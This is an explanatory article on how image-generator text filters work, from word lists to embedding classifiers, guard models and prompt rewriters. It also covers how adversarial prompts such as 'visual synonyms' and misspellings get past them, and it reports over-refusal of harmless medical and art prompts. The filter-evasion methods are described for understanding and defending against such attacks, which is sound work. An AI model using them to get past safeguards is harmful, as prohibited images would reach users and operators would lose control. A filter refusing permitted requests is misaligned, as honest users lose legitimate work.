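# Text filters for image generators and the adversarial prompts written to get past them

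## How a prompt becomes a picture, and where a filter can stop it

An image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. A user who types "a lighthouse at dusk" gets a new picture some seconds later. Well-known examples are Midjourney, the image tools inside OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, and Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download. People make about 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

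The companies that run image generators prohibit some pictures, commonly sexual images and gore, and often other people's trademarks. They enforce these rules with text filters, a term that covers any check that can refuse or change a prompt before a picture is made. The first text filters were lists of banned words. Users got around them by choosing other words, so companies added filters that assess what a prompt means. Users and researchers responded with adversarial prompts, which pass the filter and still produce the prohibited picture.

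### From text to picture

Stable Diffusion is a convenient example because researchers can examine its parts. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026) divides its work into four stages. First, a text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar meanings lie close together. (Strictly, the encoder produces one list for each word or piece of a word, and a program that compares whole prompts combines these into one.) The system then generates random noise, similar to television static. Next, an image model removes the noise gradually, typically over 50 steps, with the embedding guiding each step. Finally, a decoder expands the result into a full-resolution picture.

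A model that works this way is called a diffusion model. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) describes how developers train one. They add noise to a real image step by step until nothing of the image remains, and they train a neural network to predict that noise so that the system can subtract it. After enough training, the network can start from random noise and produce a new image.

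Text enters through cross-attention, a calculation that scores each region of the unfinished picture against each part of the embedding and lets the high-scoring parts shape that region. A second device strengthens the effect of the prompt. At every step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt $s$ and once with an empty text $\varnothing$, and the system scales the difference by a factor $\gamma$:

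$$\tilde{\epsilon}(x_t \mid s) = \epsilon(x_t \mid \varnothing) + \gamma\,[\epsilon(x_t \mid s) - \epsilon(x_t \mid \varnothing)]$$

Here $x_t$ is the unfinished picture and $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise. With $\gamma = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and larger values make the picture follow the text more closely. Much of this effect occurs in the early steps. In one demonstration, Liu and colleagues used a prompt describing a bloody scene for the first step only and one describing a dog on grass for the rest, and the finished picture still contained blood.

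Two features of image generation matter for filters: the image model receives only the numbers that the encoder made from the user's words, never the words themselves, and its output also depends on random noise. Liu and colleagues write the process as $I = G(s, z)$, where $I$ is the picture, $G$ the generator, $s$ the prompt and $z$ the random element, which a number called the seed usually fixes. A different $z$ gives a different picture from the same prompt, so an offensive prompt sometimes yields a harmless picture, and a prompt that looks harmless can yield an offensive one under particular seeds.

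Newer systems put a language model in front of the image model, or merge the two. When OpenAI added its image model DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023, GPT-4, the language model behind the chatbot, wrote the image prompts instead of users. It added detail where a request was vague, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company's account of the system's risks and safeguards. In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into the chat model itself, GPT-4o. It generates pictures autoregressively, which means piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before it, whereas DALL·E uses diffusion, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). Users can also refine a picture in conversation, as OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* describes, so a filter may have to assess a request spread over many messages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) introduced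 a "thinking mode" that reasons about the request and can search the web before generating a picture. OpenAI trained it to turn hostile requests into safe ones. On prompts that OpenAI had written to elicit violations, 6.7 percent of the pictures made in this mode broke the policy before any blocking, compared with 22.0 percent in the ordinary mode.

### Where a check can sit

Checking the raw text takes the least compute because it happens before the service starts generating a picture. A check on the embedding comes one step later and works with the kind of numbers the image model uses. If a language model rewrites the request, a check can examine the rewritten prompt, which is the text the generator will act on. An image check examines the finished picture before the user sees it. Less commonly, a check can examine the half-denoised picture. Liu and colleagues built a detector for this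 stage because the early steps already fix the layout.

A text filter that finds a violation can refuse the prompt or replace it with a revised one before generation, which is called prompt rewriting. Unlike a refusal, a rewritten prompt may not be visible to the user. DALL·E 3 launched with both refusals and rewriting, alongside banned-word lists, classifiers (programs trained to sort items into categories) that checked the conversation, and a check on the image. Its rewriting step removed the names of public figures and described branded objects generically. OpenAI also used rewriting to vary the people in its pictures, but early versions altered what users had asked for, sometimes adding people to scenes or giving human traits to nonhuman things.

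By September 2026, OpenAI had moved much of its checking to language models. According to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a language model first checks whether the request violates policy, before anything reaches the image model. A second model, trained to reason about the user's intent and the content policy, then examines the text and any uploaded pictures, and later the finished picture.

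All these arrangements fit one formula. Let $F(s) = 1$ if the text filter passes the prompt and $0$ if it refuses, and let $H(I)$ do the same for the image check. The picture reaches the user only if

$$F(s) \times H(G(s, z)) = 1$$

Each factor is 0 or 1, so a single refusal stops the picture. If the service rewrites $s$ into $R(s)$, the generator uses $R(s)$, and the filter can check either version or both.

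In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 in its ordinary mode, graders found 685 pictures that violated the policy. The prompt checks alone would have stopped 529 of them, the image checks alone 598, and the two together 658, leaving 27 that passed both. If the two kinds of check had failed independently, about 20 would have passed both, so they were somewhat more likely to miss the same pictures than independent checks would be.

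The same multiplication lowers the chance that an honest user's request gets through, since it also has to pass every check. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generation on prompts from red-teamers, people who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. When OpenAI added the chat model's own refusals to the other safeguards, violations fell from 4.5 to 2.9 percent, but over-refusal (refusing requests that the policy allows) rose from 5.9 to 14.4 percent.

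The formula also shows that a text filter can only predict whether a picture will break the rule, because $F$ depends on $s$ alone, while $I$ also depends on $z$ and the generator. If a prompt gives a prohibited picture under one seed and a harmless one under another, no verdict on the text can be right about both. $H$ checks the picture itself, but it can only run after the service has generated the picture and the user has waited for it.

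### The umbrella service

A harmless stand-in makes the mechanics easier to follow. Imagine a service that forbids pictures of umbrellas, for reasons of its own.

The simplest text filter is a word list, which refuses any prompt containing a listed word or phrase. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test prompts for image generators, distinguishes these lists from classifiers that work on the text's embedding. Those classifiers are one kind of semantic filter, a text filter based on what a prompt means and not only which words it contains. Another kind is the guard model, a language model that receives a written policy and a request and outputs whether the request breaks the policy.

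Three prompts are enough to pull the word list and the semantic filter apart.

| Prompt | Word list containing "umbrella" | Ideal semantic filter | Umbrella in the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman holding a red umbrella | Refuses | Refuses | Yes |
| An umbrella pine on a hill above Rome | Refuses | Passes | No, it is a tree |
| A man in the rain, gripping a curved handle, with a dome of black cloth on thin metal ribs over his head | Passes | Refuses | Very probably |

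The word list handles the plain request correctly, but it misses the man in the rain and wrongly blocks the other prompt. Adding "dome" and "ribs" to the list would catch the man in the rain, but it would also block pictures of cathedrals and barbecues.

A semantic filter can catch him by comparing embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers when one treats them as arrows from a common starting point:

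$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, so only their directions affect the similarity. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the encoder turns "umbrella" into $(3, 4)$ and the description of the man in the rain into $(4, 3)$. The top is $3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3 = 24$. Each arrow has length 5, since $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$, so the bottom is 25, and the similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$. The similarity ranges from 1, when the arrows point the same way, to −1, when they point in opposite directions. A similarity of 0 means the arrows are at a right angle, which we read as unrelated.

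A filter that refuses everything above 0.9 would stop this prompt, even though it contains no word on the list. The choice of cut-off is a judgment that depends on the encoder and the purpose. Zhang and colleagues used 0.8 on a similarity score from the encoder CLIP to remove near-duplicates from their collection, rather than to refuse prompts. A high score doesn't prove a violation. A crude encoder might well place "umbrella pine" close to "umbrella", and the filter would then refuse an honest user's prompt, just as the word list would.

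### What makes a prompt adversarial

The description of the man in the rain is an adversarial prompt against the word list if it meets two conditions:

1. The text filter lets it through: $F(s) = 1$.
2. The generator turns it into a picture with the prohibited content: $G(s, z)$ shows an umbrella.

Zhang and colleagues also require attackers to get past the filter and make the generator produce the risky image. If the service also runs an image check, $H$, the picture must pass it before anyone receives it. A jailbreak is a successful use of an adversarial prompt against a system's safeguards. Whether a prompt counts as adversarial depends on the filter, the generator and the policy. The man-in-the-rain prompt is no threat to a service whose semantic filter detects it or whose generator is too weak to draw the man properly.

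Many prompts meet only the first condition. Someone who wants a picture of an umbrella might write "something to keep the rain off", which passes the word list, but the generator may draw a harmless bus shelter instead. A harmless picture was also the most common result in OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5. Of the prompts that OpenAI designed to produce violations, 77.0 percent ended in a harmless picture on the model version called Sunburst, the safeguards blocked 21.9 percent, and 1.09 percent ended in a prohibited picture that the user would have seen. Counting every delivered picture as a success for the attacker would put the safeguards' failure rate at 78 percent, about seventy times too high.

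The same confusion affects older collections of test prompts, whose makers often labeled prompts as risky from the text alone. Zhang and colleagues generated pictures from several of these collections and found that only 32 percent of the pictures from I2P, a widely used set, were risky. The figure was 74 percent for their own set, from which they had removed prompts that failed to produce the intended content. OpenAI had a similar problem when it built the image check for DALL·E 3. It first labeled training pictures by whether a text filter had flagged their prompts, but flagged prompts could still give safe pictures, and the wrong labels made the check less accurate until OpenAI cleaned them.

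Because of the random element, a prompt meets the second condition only with some probability. Zhang and colleagues generate two pictures for each prompt and count a success if either is risky. Under that rule, a prompt that yields a prohibited picture three times in ten succeeds about half the time ($1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$).

Neither condition depends on what the user intended. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced suggestive pictures from innocent descriptions of people, and it treated these cases separately from prompts in which the user had chosen innocuous words to get a prohibited picture. The distinction matters when a company decides whether to warn or ban a user, but the two cases are alike for the filter because in both an acceptable text led to a prohibited picture.

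## Deciding what to prohibit and starting with a word list

A company that wants a text filter first has to decide what to block, and a content policy rarely settles that. OpenAI prohibited violent, adult and political content "among other categories" for DALL·E 2, the image generator it previewed in April 2022. Midjourney originally asked users to keep their pictures within PG-13, the American film rating that cautions parents of children under 13. A program can't check a prompt against a rule that loose, so before choosing words to block, the company has to split its policy into categories and define each one closely enough that two people would sort most prompts the same way.

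Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* define gore to include detached body parts, cannibalism, blood, pictures of shooting or bombing someone, and pestilence. Adult content includes people in showers and on toilets. An earlier version of the guidelines counted "deformed bodies" as gore, which could cover a portrait of a disabled person, while the current one has "mutilated bodies". Midjourney also tells users that an input isn't necessarily allowed just because the filter doesn't block it.

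The umbrella service's staff would have to do the same work on a small scale. They would have to decide whether to prohibit parasols, paper cocktail umbrellas, and a furled umbrella in a hallway stand. If they permit parasols, they would leave the word "parasol" off the list, even though the generator may draw something that looks exactly like an umbrella.

Categories can also mislead a company about how well its filter works, since a request may fit a prohibited category without leading to anything harmful. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* system card reports that by September 2026 the company had moved its evaluations away from matching items against a fixed taxonomy of categories and toward assessing the risk of a harmful picture.

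### Why some categories are hard to list

An umbrella has one common name, so a word list with a dozen entries, covering the plural, slang and common misspellings, would catch most direct requests for one.

Violence is harder because it is an event, and almost any object can be part of it. The words for it also appear in harmless phrases such as "shooting star" and "killer whale". Degree and setting matter too. A policy might allow a battle painting in a museum style but prohibit a realistic photograph of the same battle. In *This Prompt Contains Prohibited Words* (2025), the art historian Benjamin Zweig reports that DALL·E 2 produced pictures for "the crucifixion" but refused a short description of the crucifixion that mentioned the nails and the wound, and he could not work out what separated the allowed prompts from the refused ones.

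Politicians' names are easier to list, but someone still has to decide which ones to ban. In April 2023 the photography site PetaPixel asked Midjourney for a portrait of Joe Biden surrounded by Disney characters and received one. The same prompt with President Xi's name produced a message that the phrase was banned, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023). Midjourney's founder, David Holz, defended the ban as a trade-off, saying that political satire was taboo in China and that satire by "random people" on Midjourney added very little. The ban is broader than that reasoning, since it blocks flattering portraits as well as satire.

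Midjourney's guidelines also prohibit pictures made for political campaigns or to deceive people. Whether a picture breaks these rules depends on what the user does with it, which may not be clear from the prompt.

An image generator can draw a public figure even when the prompt doesn't name one. DALL·E 3 occasionally did this in an early trial. OpenAI analyzed more than 100,000 requests from that trial and found about 3,500 images containing public figures. It extended its list of names in response, but it also had ChatGPT refuse some requests and added a check for public figures in the finished images.

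### How a list works, and how it fails

A word-list filter blocks any prompt that contains one of its entries. It can match whole words only, so an entry for "umbrella" won't catch "umbrellas" unless the plural is listed too. Or it can match the same letters anywhere in the text, which catches the plural but can also block harmless words that contain a short entry, as "Sussex" contains "sex". In March 2023, a user of Adobe's image generator Firefly complained that they couldn't get a picture of a sextant. Letter matching would explain this, though Adobe gave that user no public reason.

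Under either choice, adding words to the list can only increase refusals. Suppose the umbrella service receives 10,000 prompts in a day, 100 of which would produce an umbrella. Ninety of those 100 contain the word "umbrella", and so do five harmless prompts, such as ones about umbrella pines. With only that word on its list, the service refuses 95 prompts, 90 of them correctly, and misses ten that would produce an umbrella.

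The operator finds "ribs" in three of the ten misses and adds it to the list. Seven prompts for umbrellas still get through, and the new entry also blocks 40 prompts about skeletons and barbecues. That makes 40 of its 43 matches wrong, compared with 5 of 95 for the first entry.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern should be common. The most obvious words make the best entries, and they go on the list first. The remaining descriptions use ordinary words, and blocking any of those words also blocks many honest prompts. The Decoder's *Midjourney ends free image creation but finally comes to the web* made the same point about a real list in spring 2023, after fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest had spread online. Midjourney blocked the word "arrest", but users could get around the block fairly easily by rewording, and the company could not keep adding words without making its product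 much less useful.

### The wrong refusals of 2022 and 2023

DALL·E 2 wrongly refused prompts from the start. At a demonstration in April 2022, it declined to draw "a pig with the head of a sheep". The New York Times' *Meet DALL-E, the A.I. That Draws Anything at Your Command* (2022) reported that OpenAI thought the combination of "pig" and "head" had most likely triggered its filters against bullying. If so, the filter was reacting to combinations of words, which is a little more refined than matching a list of single words. In May, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) said that the company had improved its text filters after early users had made over 3 million images.

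Zweig prompted DALL·E 2 with 48 short descriptions of biblical paintings, written by the poet Prudentius around the year 400. It refused many of them, including the Adoration of the Magi, the scene of the wise men bringing gifts to the infant Christ, which churches and shops display every Christmas. Zweig changed the text a little at a time and concluded that the filter was blocking "virgin", "breast" and "womb". DALL·E 2 produced a picture only after Zweig had replaced or cut all three words, and by then the text had lost much of the poet's meaning. A few weeks later another service, NightCafe, refused the title "Massacre of the Innocents", a common subject in medieval and early modern art, with a message that the prompt contained prohibited words.

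In February 2023, it emerged that Midjourney's list blocked medical terms for the reproductive system, including "placenta", "fallopian tubes" and "cervix". PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) reports that Holz called this a temporary measure against violent and sexualized images. Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst, first noticed the block when she wanted a fun picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ.

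In April the journalist Debbie Nathan tested more terms for The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion*. Nathan asked DALL·E 2 and Midjourney for the pills used in medication abortion, in the style of Matisse. Both refused. Midjourney's message named "abortion" as the banned word and threatened to revoke access, while DALL·E 2's said only that the request might not follow the content policy. Further tests on Midjourney found these results:

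| Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|
| liver, kidney | uterine, cervix |
| stethoscope | speculum |
| | condom, IUD |

None of the blocked words in the table describes anything pornographic. They may have been on the list because the model tended to produce sexual or gory pictures when a prompt included them. In that case the entries worked around a fault in the model, but they also blocked people who wanted pictures about women's health. Nathan thought the companies didn't intend to censor the subject, and the tests give no reason to think otherwise, but the effect on those people was the same.

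Adobe Firefly is a rarer case because the company's own staff answered complaints about individual words. The forum thread *Show words omitted from prompt or violates content guidelines* (2023) collected these complaints starting in March 2023, when Firefly was in testing. Users reported blocks on a bullet chart, a type of business graph, and on a company whose name included "knob". One complaint, about "pistol" in a prompt for a figure from the cowboy era, came from an account marked as an Adobe employee's. In another thread, *Normal words flagged as unsafe*, stanflow (2023) reported the same problem in June with a prompt for the inside of a blood vessel.

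The staff corrected some of this word by word. On April 19 an employee promised to take "brutalism", the name of an architectural style, off the banned list. A week later "ominous" came off too, after a user had asked for storm clouds over a hiking bridge. "Handicapped" was harder to settle. After a wheelchair user asked for a sticker with the handicapped symbol, an employee replied in *Show words omitted from prompt or violates content guidelines* that Adobe had flagged the word as potentially derogatory and that several teams would discuss it. Other wheelchair users said it wasn't derogatory to them. The word can be an insult or a plain description, so whether to block it depends on how someone uses it, and an employee had already conceded in April that Firefly was not interpreting context or intent.

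Firefly sometimes deleted the offending word and drew the rest instead of refusing the prompt. This is gentler, but it can leave the prompt incomplete. If the umbrella service did this, "a woman holding a red umbrella" would become "a woman holding a red", which doesn't specify the object. Adobe also didn't tell users which word it had removed. An employee explained on April 18 that this was deliberate, because naming the word would help people fix an honest prompt but might also encourage them to keep trying others until one worked. Midjourney had chosen to name the word. Hiding it probably protects less than it seems to, since Zweig found three of DALL·E 2's banned words by trial and error with no hint from the service.

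### The failure OpenAI foresaw

The other weakness of word lists is that a prompt can ask for something that looks like the filtered thing. OpenAI's system card, *DALL·E 2 Preview – Risks and Limitations*, called such prompts "visual synonyms" in April 2022, before most people could use the model. For example, a man in the rain under a dome of black cloth is a visual synonym for a man with an umbrella. An online essay about using the system, *or, of assumptions, biases and filters*, reproduces the key passage. OpenAI had removed explicit pictures from the training data, which seemed to weaken the model's response to direct requests, but users could still get similar results by describing what the prohibited picture would look like.

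The card also named a remedy, which was for OpenAI to train prompt classifiers on the content that prompts lead to as well as on the explicit language in them. To build such a classifier, a company has to generate pictures from many prompts, record which prompts gave prohibited pictures, and train a program to recognize such prompts from their text. A word list needs none of that work, but it contains no information about what the generator does with a sentence.

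The Intercept's tests support the warning. Midjourney refused Rockwell's request for a gynecological examination. A spelling variant of the medical term got past the list and produced what the list was meant to prevent, pictures of nudity and injuries that had nothing to do with medicine. Nathan repeated the test and got worse images. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that locking down prompts gives "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". He gave no counts, and neither these tests nor the complaints to Adobe can show how often either error occurred, because people report the refusals that annoy them but not the prompts that work.

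Visual synonyms had been a problem for DALL·E 2, and in October 2023, a year and a half after the first warning, OpenAI reported that early versions of DALL·E 3 were still vulnerable to them. It concluded that it needed several layers of protection.

### Midjourney drops its list

Holz told The Intercept in April 2023 that he was testing algorithms that would be "much smarter and won't rely on 'banned words.'" Within weeks, Midjourney announced an "AI moderator" alongside version 5.1 of its model, released on Tuesday, May 2 (Willison, 2023, *Midjourney 5.1*). According to The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*, the moderator immediately replaced word blocking for version 5 and older models, and Midjourney tested it on version 5.1 before a wider release planned for the end of that week.

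The moderator worked in two steps. A quick scan checked each prompt and could flag it. If the user objected, a more powerful AI system reviewed the prompt. Midjourney said that the moderator understood words in context, and it hoped that the two steps together would let almost every innocent prompt through. At launch, it gave no measurements to support that hope, and it said less about the risk of letting through prompts that should be blocked.

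The second step was "quite expensive", so Midjourney capped objections at 25 a day per user, not counting the successful ones.

### What still speaks for a list

That cap illustrates the main argument for lists, which is their low cost. Looking up a prompt's words in a table takes almost no computing and no noticeable time, so a service can do it for every prompt. Howe criticized locking down prompts as the cheapest and quickest thing a company could do, and wanted companies to fix the training data instead. But that costs more and can cause other problems. When OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the data for DALL·E 2, the model produced fewer pictures of women. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and aimed narrower ones at particular kinds of image, partly to undo this.

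A list is also predictable, since the same prompt gets the same result every time, and staff can trace a refusal to the entry that caused it. Adobe's employees could tell a user that "ominous" would be gone from the list in the next release because they only had to remove one word. Midjourney could likewise respond to the fake Trump pictures by adding one word. Making such changes to a trained classifier may require new examples and more training, and may change the results for other prompts.

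Word lists work best for names, because a full name usually refers to one person and has few everyday meanings. Blocking one therefore catches fewer harmless prompts than blocking "blood" does. Short or common names are the exception. In May 2023, the name "Ali" apparently spoiled a Firefly user's prompt about Ali Baba and the forty thieves.

Image generators continued to block names after the first word lists had gone out of favor. DALL·E 3 still had its list of public figures, and in March 2024, ten months after announcing its AI moderator, Midjourney began blocking pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump ahead of the US election. The Associated Press's *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* describes a test in which reporters asked for the two men shaking hands at the beach. The service returned "Banned Prompt Detected", and a second attempt set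 off an abuse alert. Holz described the measure as temporary and didn't explain how it worked, so it is unclear whether it used a word list. To users it behaved like one, since the request contained nothing objectionable apart from the names.

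## Building a filter that judges meaning

Companies and researchers have built semantic filters mainly as classifiers on embeddings, as guard models and as prompt rewriters. A service can run several together, with or without a word list.

### A classifier on embeddings

The work starts with a few thousand prompts, which staff label by the pictures they lead to, as OpenAI had suggested in 2022. The text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding $v$. The classifier multiplies each entry of $v$ by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

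$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot v + b)}}$$

During training, a program gradually adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant so that prompts marked as violations score higher and the others score lower. The service then picks a threshold based on how many misses and false alarms it can tolerate, and refuses every prompt that scores above it.

This example uses invented numbers and embeddings with only two entries to show how the umbrella service's classifier might treat four prompts. The weights are $(1, 1)$, the constant is $-6$ and the threshold is 0.5. For the woman with the red umbrella, the total is $3 + 5 - 6 = 2$, which gives a score of 0.88. In this example, the staff have also decided to permit parasols.

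| Prompt | Embedding | Similarity to "umbrella" | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman holding a red umbrella | (3, 5) | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| The man in the rain under a dome of black cloth | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| An umbrella pine on a hill above Rome | (1, 4) | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| A striped parasol on a beach | (4, 4) | 0.99 | 0.88 |

A filter that refuses every prompt with a similarity above 0.9 would stop all four, because it compares them only with the embedding of "umbrella". The trained classifier allows the pine, since harmless examples helped set its weights. But it still refuses the parasol, and more training wouldn't fix that. When embeddings have two entries, the classifier amounts to a straight line with refused prompts on one side and permitted ones on the other. If you plot the four prompts, the segment joining the two umbrellas crosses the segment joining the pine and the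 parasol, so no straight line can separate the pairs. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, which give a classifier far more ways to separate prompts, but it can still use only the distinctions that the encoder captures in the embeddings.

This design needs little extra computation if the filter can use the embedding the generator already makes of the prompt. The main expense is collecting labels, which the company may have to do again when its policy changes. Zhang and colleagues note that such classifiers also do poorly on kinds of content missing from their training data.

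### A benchmark on which the word list did best

T2I-RiskyPrompt, a collection of prompts that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2025, allows a direct comparison between a word list and classifiers. Its six categories come from the usage policies of four image generators and three large technology companies. They are pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity. These divide into 14 subcategories, some of them broad. "Bloody content" includes medical and anatomical pictures, for example, so an illustration of surgery counts as risky. The researchers gathered 12,251 prompts and kept 6,432.

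They found that existing word lists didn't cover all these categories, so they built their own. They used GPT-4o to extract the key terms from each prompt and, for most subcategories, kept about 20 of the most frequent. For three subcategories they listed every name in the prompts, which gave 202 entries for political figures, 198 for cartoon characters and 440 for logos. The whole list has 1,082 entries, counting repeats, 840 of them from those three subcategories.

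The researchers then ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4 with different filters in place: the word list, a text classifier working on embeddings, and two classifiers that check the finished picture. The table gives the percentage of prompts that still produced a risky picture in at least one of two attempts.

| Filter | All 14 subcategories (average) | Explicit pornography | Bloody content | Logos |
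|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 97.6 | 67.6 | 73.7 |
| Word list | 11.9 | 2.1 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Text classifier | 17.0 | 1.3 | 26.1 | 62.7 |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 66.2 | 17.2 | 67.0 | 73.7 |
| Image classifier Q16 | 51.0 | 83.4 | 18.0 | 72.0 |
| All four together | 8.9 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are generally easier to spot in prompts than in pictures. I would not rely on that conclusion, because the test favored the text filters, especially the word list, which was drawn from the same prompts used to test it. GPT-4o had also polished those prompts to bring out the risky category, so they make the risk more obvious than prompts written to avoid a filter would. Of the image classifiers, one does well on sexual pictures and the other on blood and violence. Averaging over 14 subcategories lowers both scores by including subjects they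 were not built to detect.

The test also included no harmless prompts, so a filter that refused everything would have had a perfect score of zero. This matters a great deal because the list includes "dark", "store", "bag" and "smoke", so a service that used it would refuse harmless requests, such as one for a picture of a book store.

The results are also not entirely consistent. The list recognizes 99.8 percent of the prompts about political figures when matched against the text alone, so it should block almost all of them. Yet 17.8 percent still produced a risky picture with the list switched on. The ranking of the filters is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

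The differences between subcategories are more useful than the averages. The text classifier barely reduced the number of logos, because it treats a brand name as an ordinary word unless someone has trained it to recognize the brand. A list of names handles logos well. The classifier did better on weapons and conflict, where 11.0 percent of prompts got a risky picture past it, compared with 22.2 percent for the list, even though the researchers had fitted the list to these prompts and used an existing classifier. Violence depends more on how the words combine, which gives a classifier an advantage. A company could reasonably use a list for names and a classifier for the rest.

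Any such result also depends on the generator. Without filters, 79.0 percent of the prompts produced a risky picture on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 92.3 percent on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, which follows instructions better. The prompts a filter misses can therefore do more harm after the company upgrades its image model, even if the filter hasn't changed.

### A guard model with a written policy

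A service can start using a guard model without collecting labeled prompts. It sends the model the policy and the user's prompt as one text and asks whether the prompt breaks the policy. The service can act on the model's answer directly. Because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, the service can also use the probability of "yes" as a score and compare it with a threshold. It can also ask which rule the prompt breaks, so that staff have a stated reason to check when a user complains.

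The umbrella service's policy might read: "Pictures may not show an umbrella, meaning a hand-held canopy against rain, whether or not the request uses the word. Parasols and plants named after umbrellas are allowed." With that policy, a good guard model might give the woman a score of 0.99, the man in the rain 0.90, the parasol 0.15 and the pine 0.02 (these scores are also invented). The parasol now passes because the policy explicitly allows it. If the staff change their minds, they can edit the policy the same afternoon, although they should still test how the edit affects other prompts.

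A guard model takes more computing time than a classifier because it is usually much larger and has to process the whole policy along with every prompt. It also checks only the prompt, so it can't predict how the generator will draw a parasol.

The filter's verdicts depend heavily on how its policy is worded. The nearest evidence comes from a related task. Zhang and colleagues had six models that accept both text and pictures judge risky pictures twice, once with the general definition of the category and once with a description of the specific things that made the picture risky. All six did better on average with the specific description. The smallest, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, went from 71.0 to 91.8 percent correct.

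The gap was widest for illegal trade, where the same model went from 2.4 to 86.0 percent. The general definition refers to the "unauthorized transport or sale" of restricted goods, but a picture can't show whether a sale is authorized. The specific descriptions name visible things, such as cash hidden in a newspaper. A policy for a guard model would benefit from doing the same.

The size of the gain is less certain. A service can't write a tailored description for a prompt it hasn't received, and the task used only risky pictures, so it didn't measure how often a detailed policy would cause false alarms. More detail didn't always help. A mid-sized Qwen model recognized 91.4 percent of explicit pictures when given the general definition but only 60.4 percent when given the specific descriptions. A policy that lists only visible details starts to resemble a word list and can miss anything its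 writers forgot.

### Rewriting instead of refusing

A rewriter changes the prompt so that the generator has nothing prohibited to draw. "A woman holding a red umbrella" might become "a woman in a red raincoat", and the prompt's invented classifier score would drop from 0.88 to 0.05. The user gets a picture, though not quite the one they asked for. The prompt about the umbrella pine should come back unchanged. The prompt about the man in the rain is harder, because the rewriter has to recognize the dome of black cloth as an umbrella before it can remove it. If it only tidies the language, it may write "a man under a black umbrella". The umbrella is still there, but this version would help a service that checks the prompt again after rewriting, since even a word list could now catch it.

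The simplest rewriter is an ordinary language model with instructions. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) used one for comparison. It gave GPT-4o-mini a list of prohibited terms and told it to preserve the user's meaning, add no details, and return harmless prompts unchanged.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a prompt rewriter called POSI. They took risky prompts from the I2P collection and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write a clean version of each, following a few examples written by hand. GPT refused some, which left 3,390 pairs. The researchers then trained LLaMA, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate these rewrites.

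Imitation alone wasn't enough, because a clean-looking prompt can still give an inappropriate picture. In a second stage, the rewriter therefore produced new versions, Stable Diffusion drew them, and a program scored the pictures. The reward for turning the prompt $x$ into $x'$ was

$$R(x, x') = 5(1 - q) + \min(0.31,\, c) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(x' \mid x)}{\pi_0(x' \mid x)}$$

Here $q$ is an image classifier's confidence that the picture is inappropriate, and $c$ measures how well the picture matches the text. Both are averages over several pictures. The last term is a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, that grows as the rewriter $\pi$ drifts from $\pi_0$, its state after the first stage. It keeps the rewriter from producing nonsense that happens to score well.

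The formula puts far more weight on safety than on what the user asked for. A picture can earn up to 5 points for being harmless but at most 0.31 for matching the prompt. Wu and colleagues had $c$ compare the picture with the rewritten prompt rather than the original because this made training more stable. As a result, a rewriter that changed the subject completely could still get the full score for matching. Only the penalty and what the rewriter learned in the first stage keep its prompts close to the user's request.

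The test of POSI used 300 prompts from I2P, with ten pictures for each. The share of inappropriate pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 49 to 24 percent. With only the first stage of training it was 38 percent, so the feedback from pictures accounted for much of the drop. The classifier that supplied $q$ also helped to produce these figures, which could make the rewriter look better than it is. With a different classifier, though, the share fell by a similar proportion, from 25 to 13 percent. It also fell from 45 to 25 percent on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which POSI had not trained on.

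The researchers also measured how closely the pictures matched the user's original prompts. When they combined POSI with methods that steer the image model away from certain content, the match fell by 12 percent on average. That is a fairly small loss, but all the prompts came from a risky collection, so the figure doesn't measure how POSI affects innocent requests.

The researchers also wrote 20 prompts that both DALL·E 3 and Midjourney refused. After POSI rewrote them, DALL·E 3 produced pictures for 18 and Midjourney for 19. This is encouraging for users who would otherwise get nothing, but passing a filter is a weak test of a rewriter, since a prompt that merely hid its content better would also pass. Someone has to look at the pictures to tell whether the content was removed or just hidden, and the researchers did so for only a few examples.

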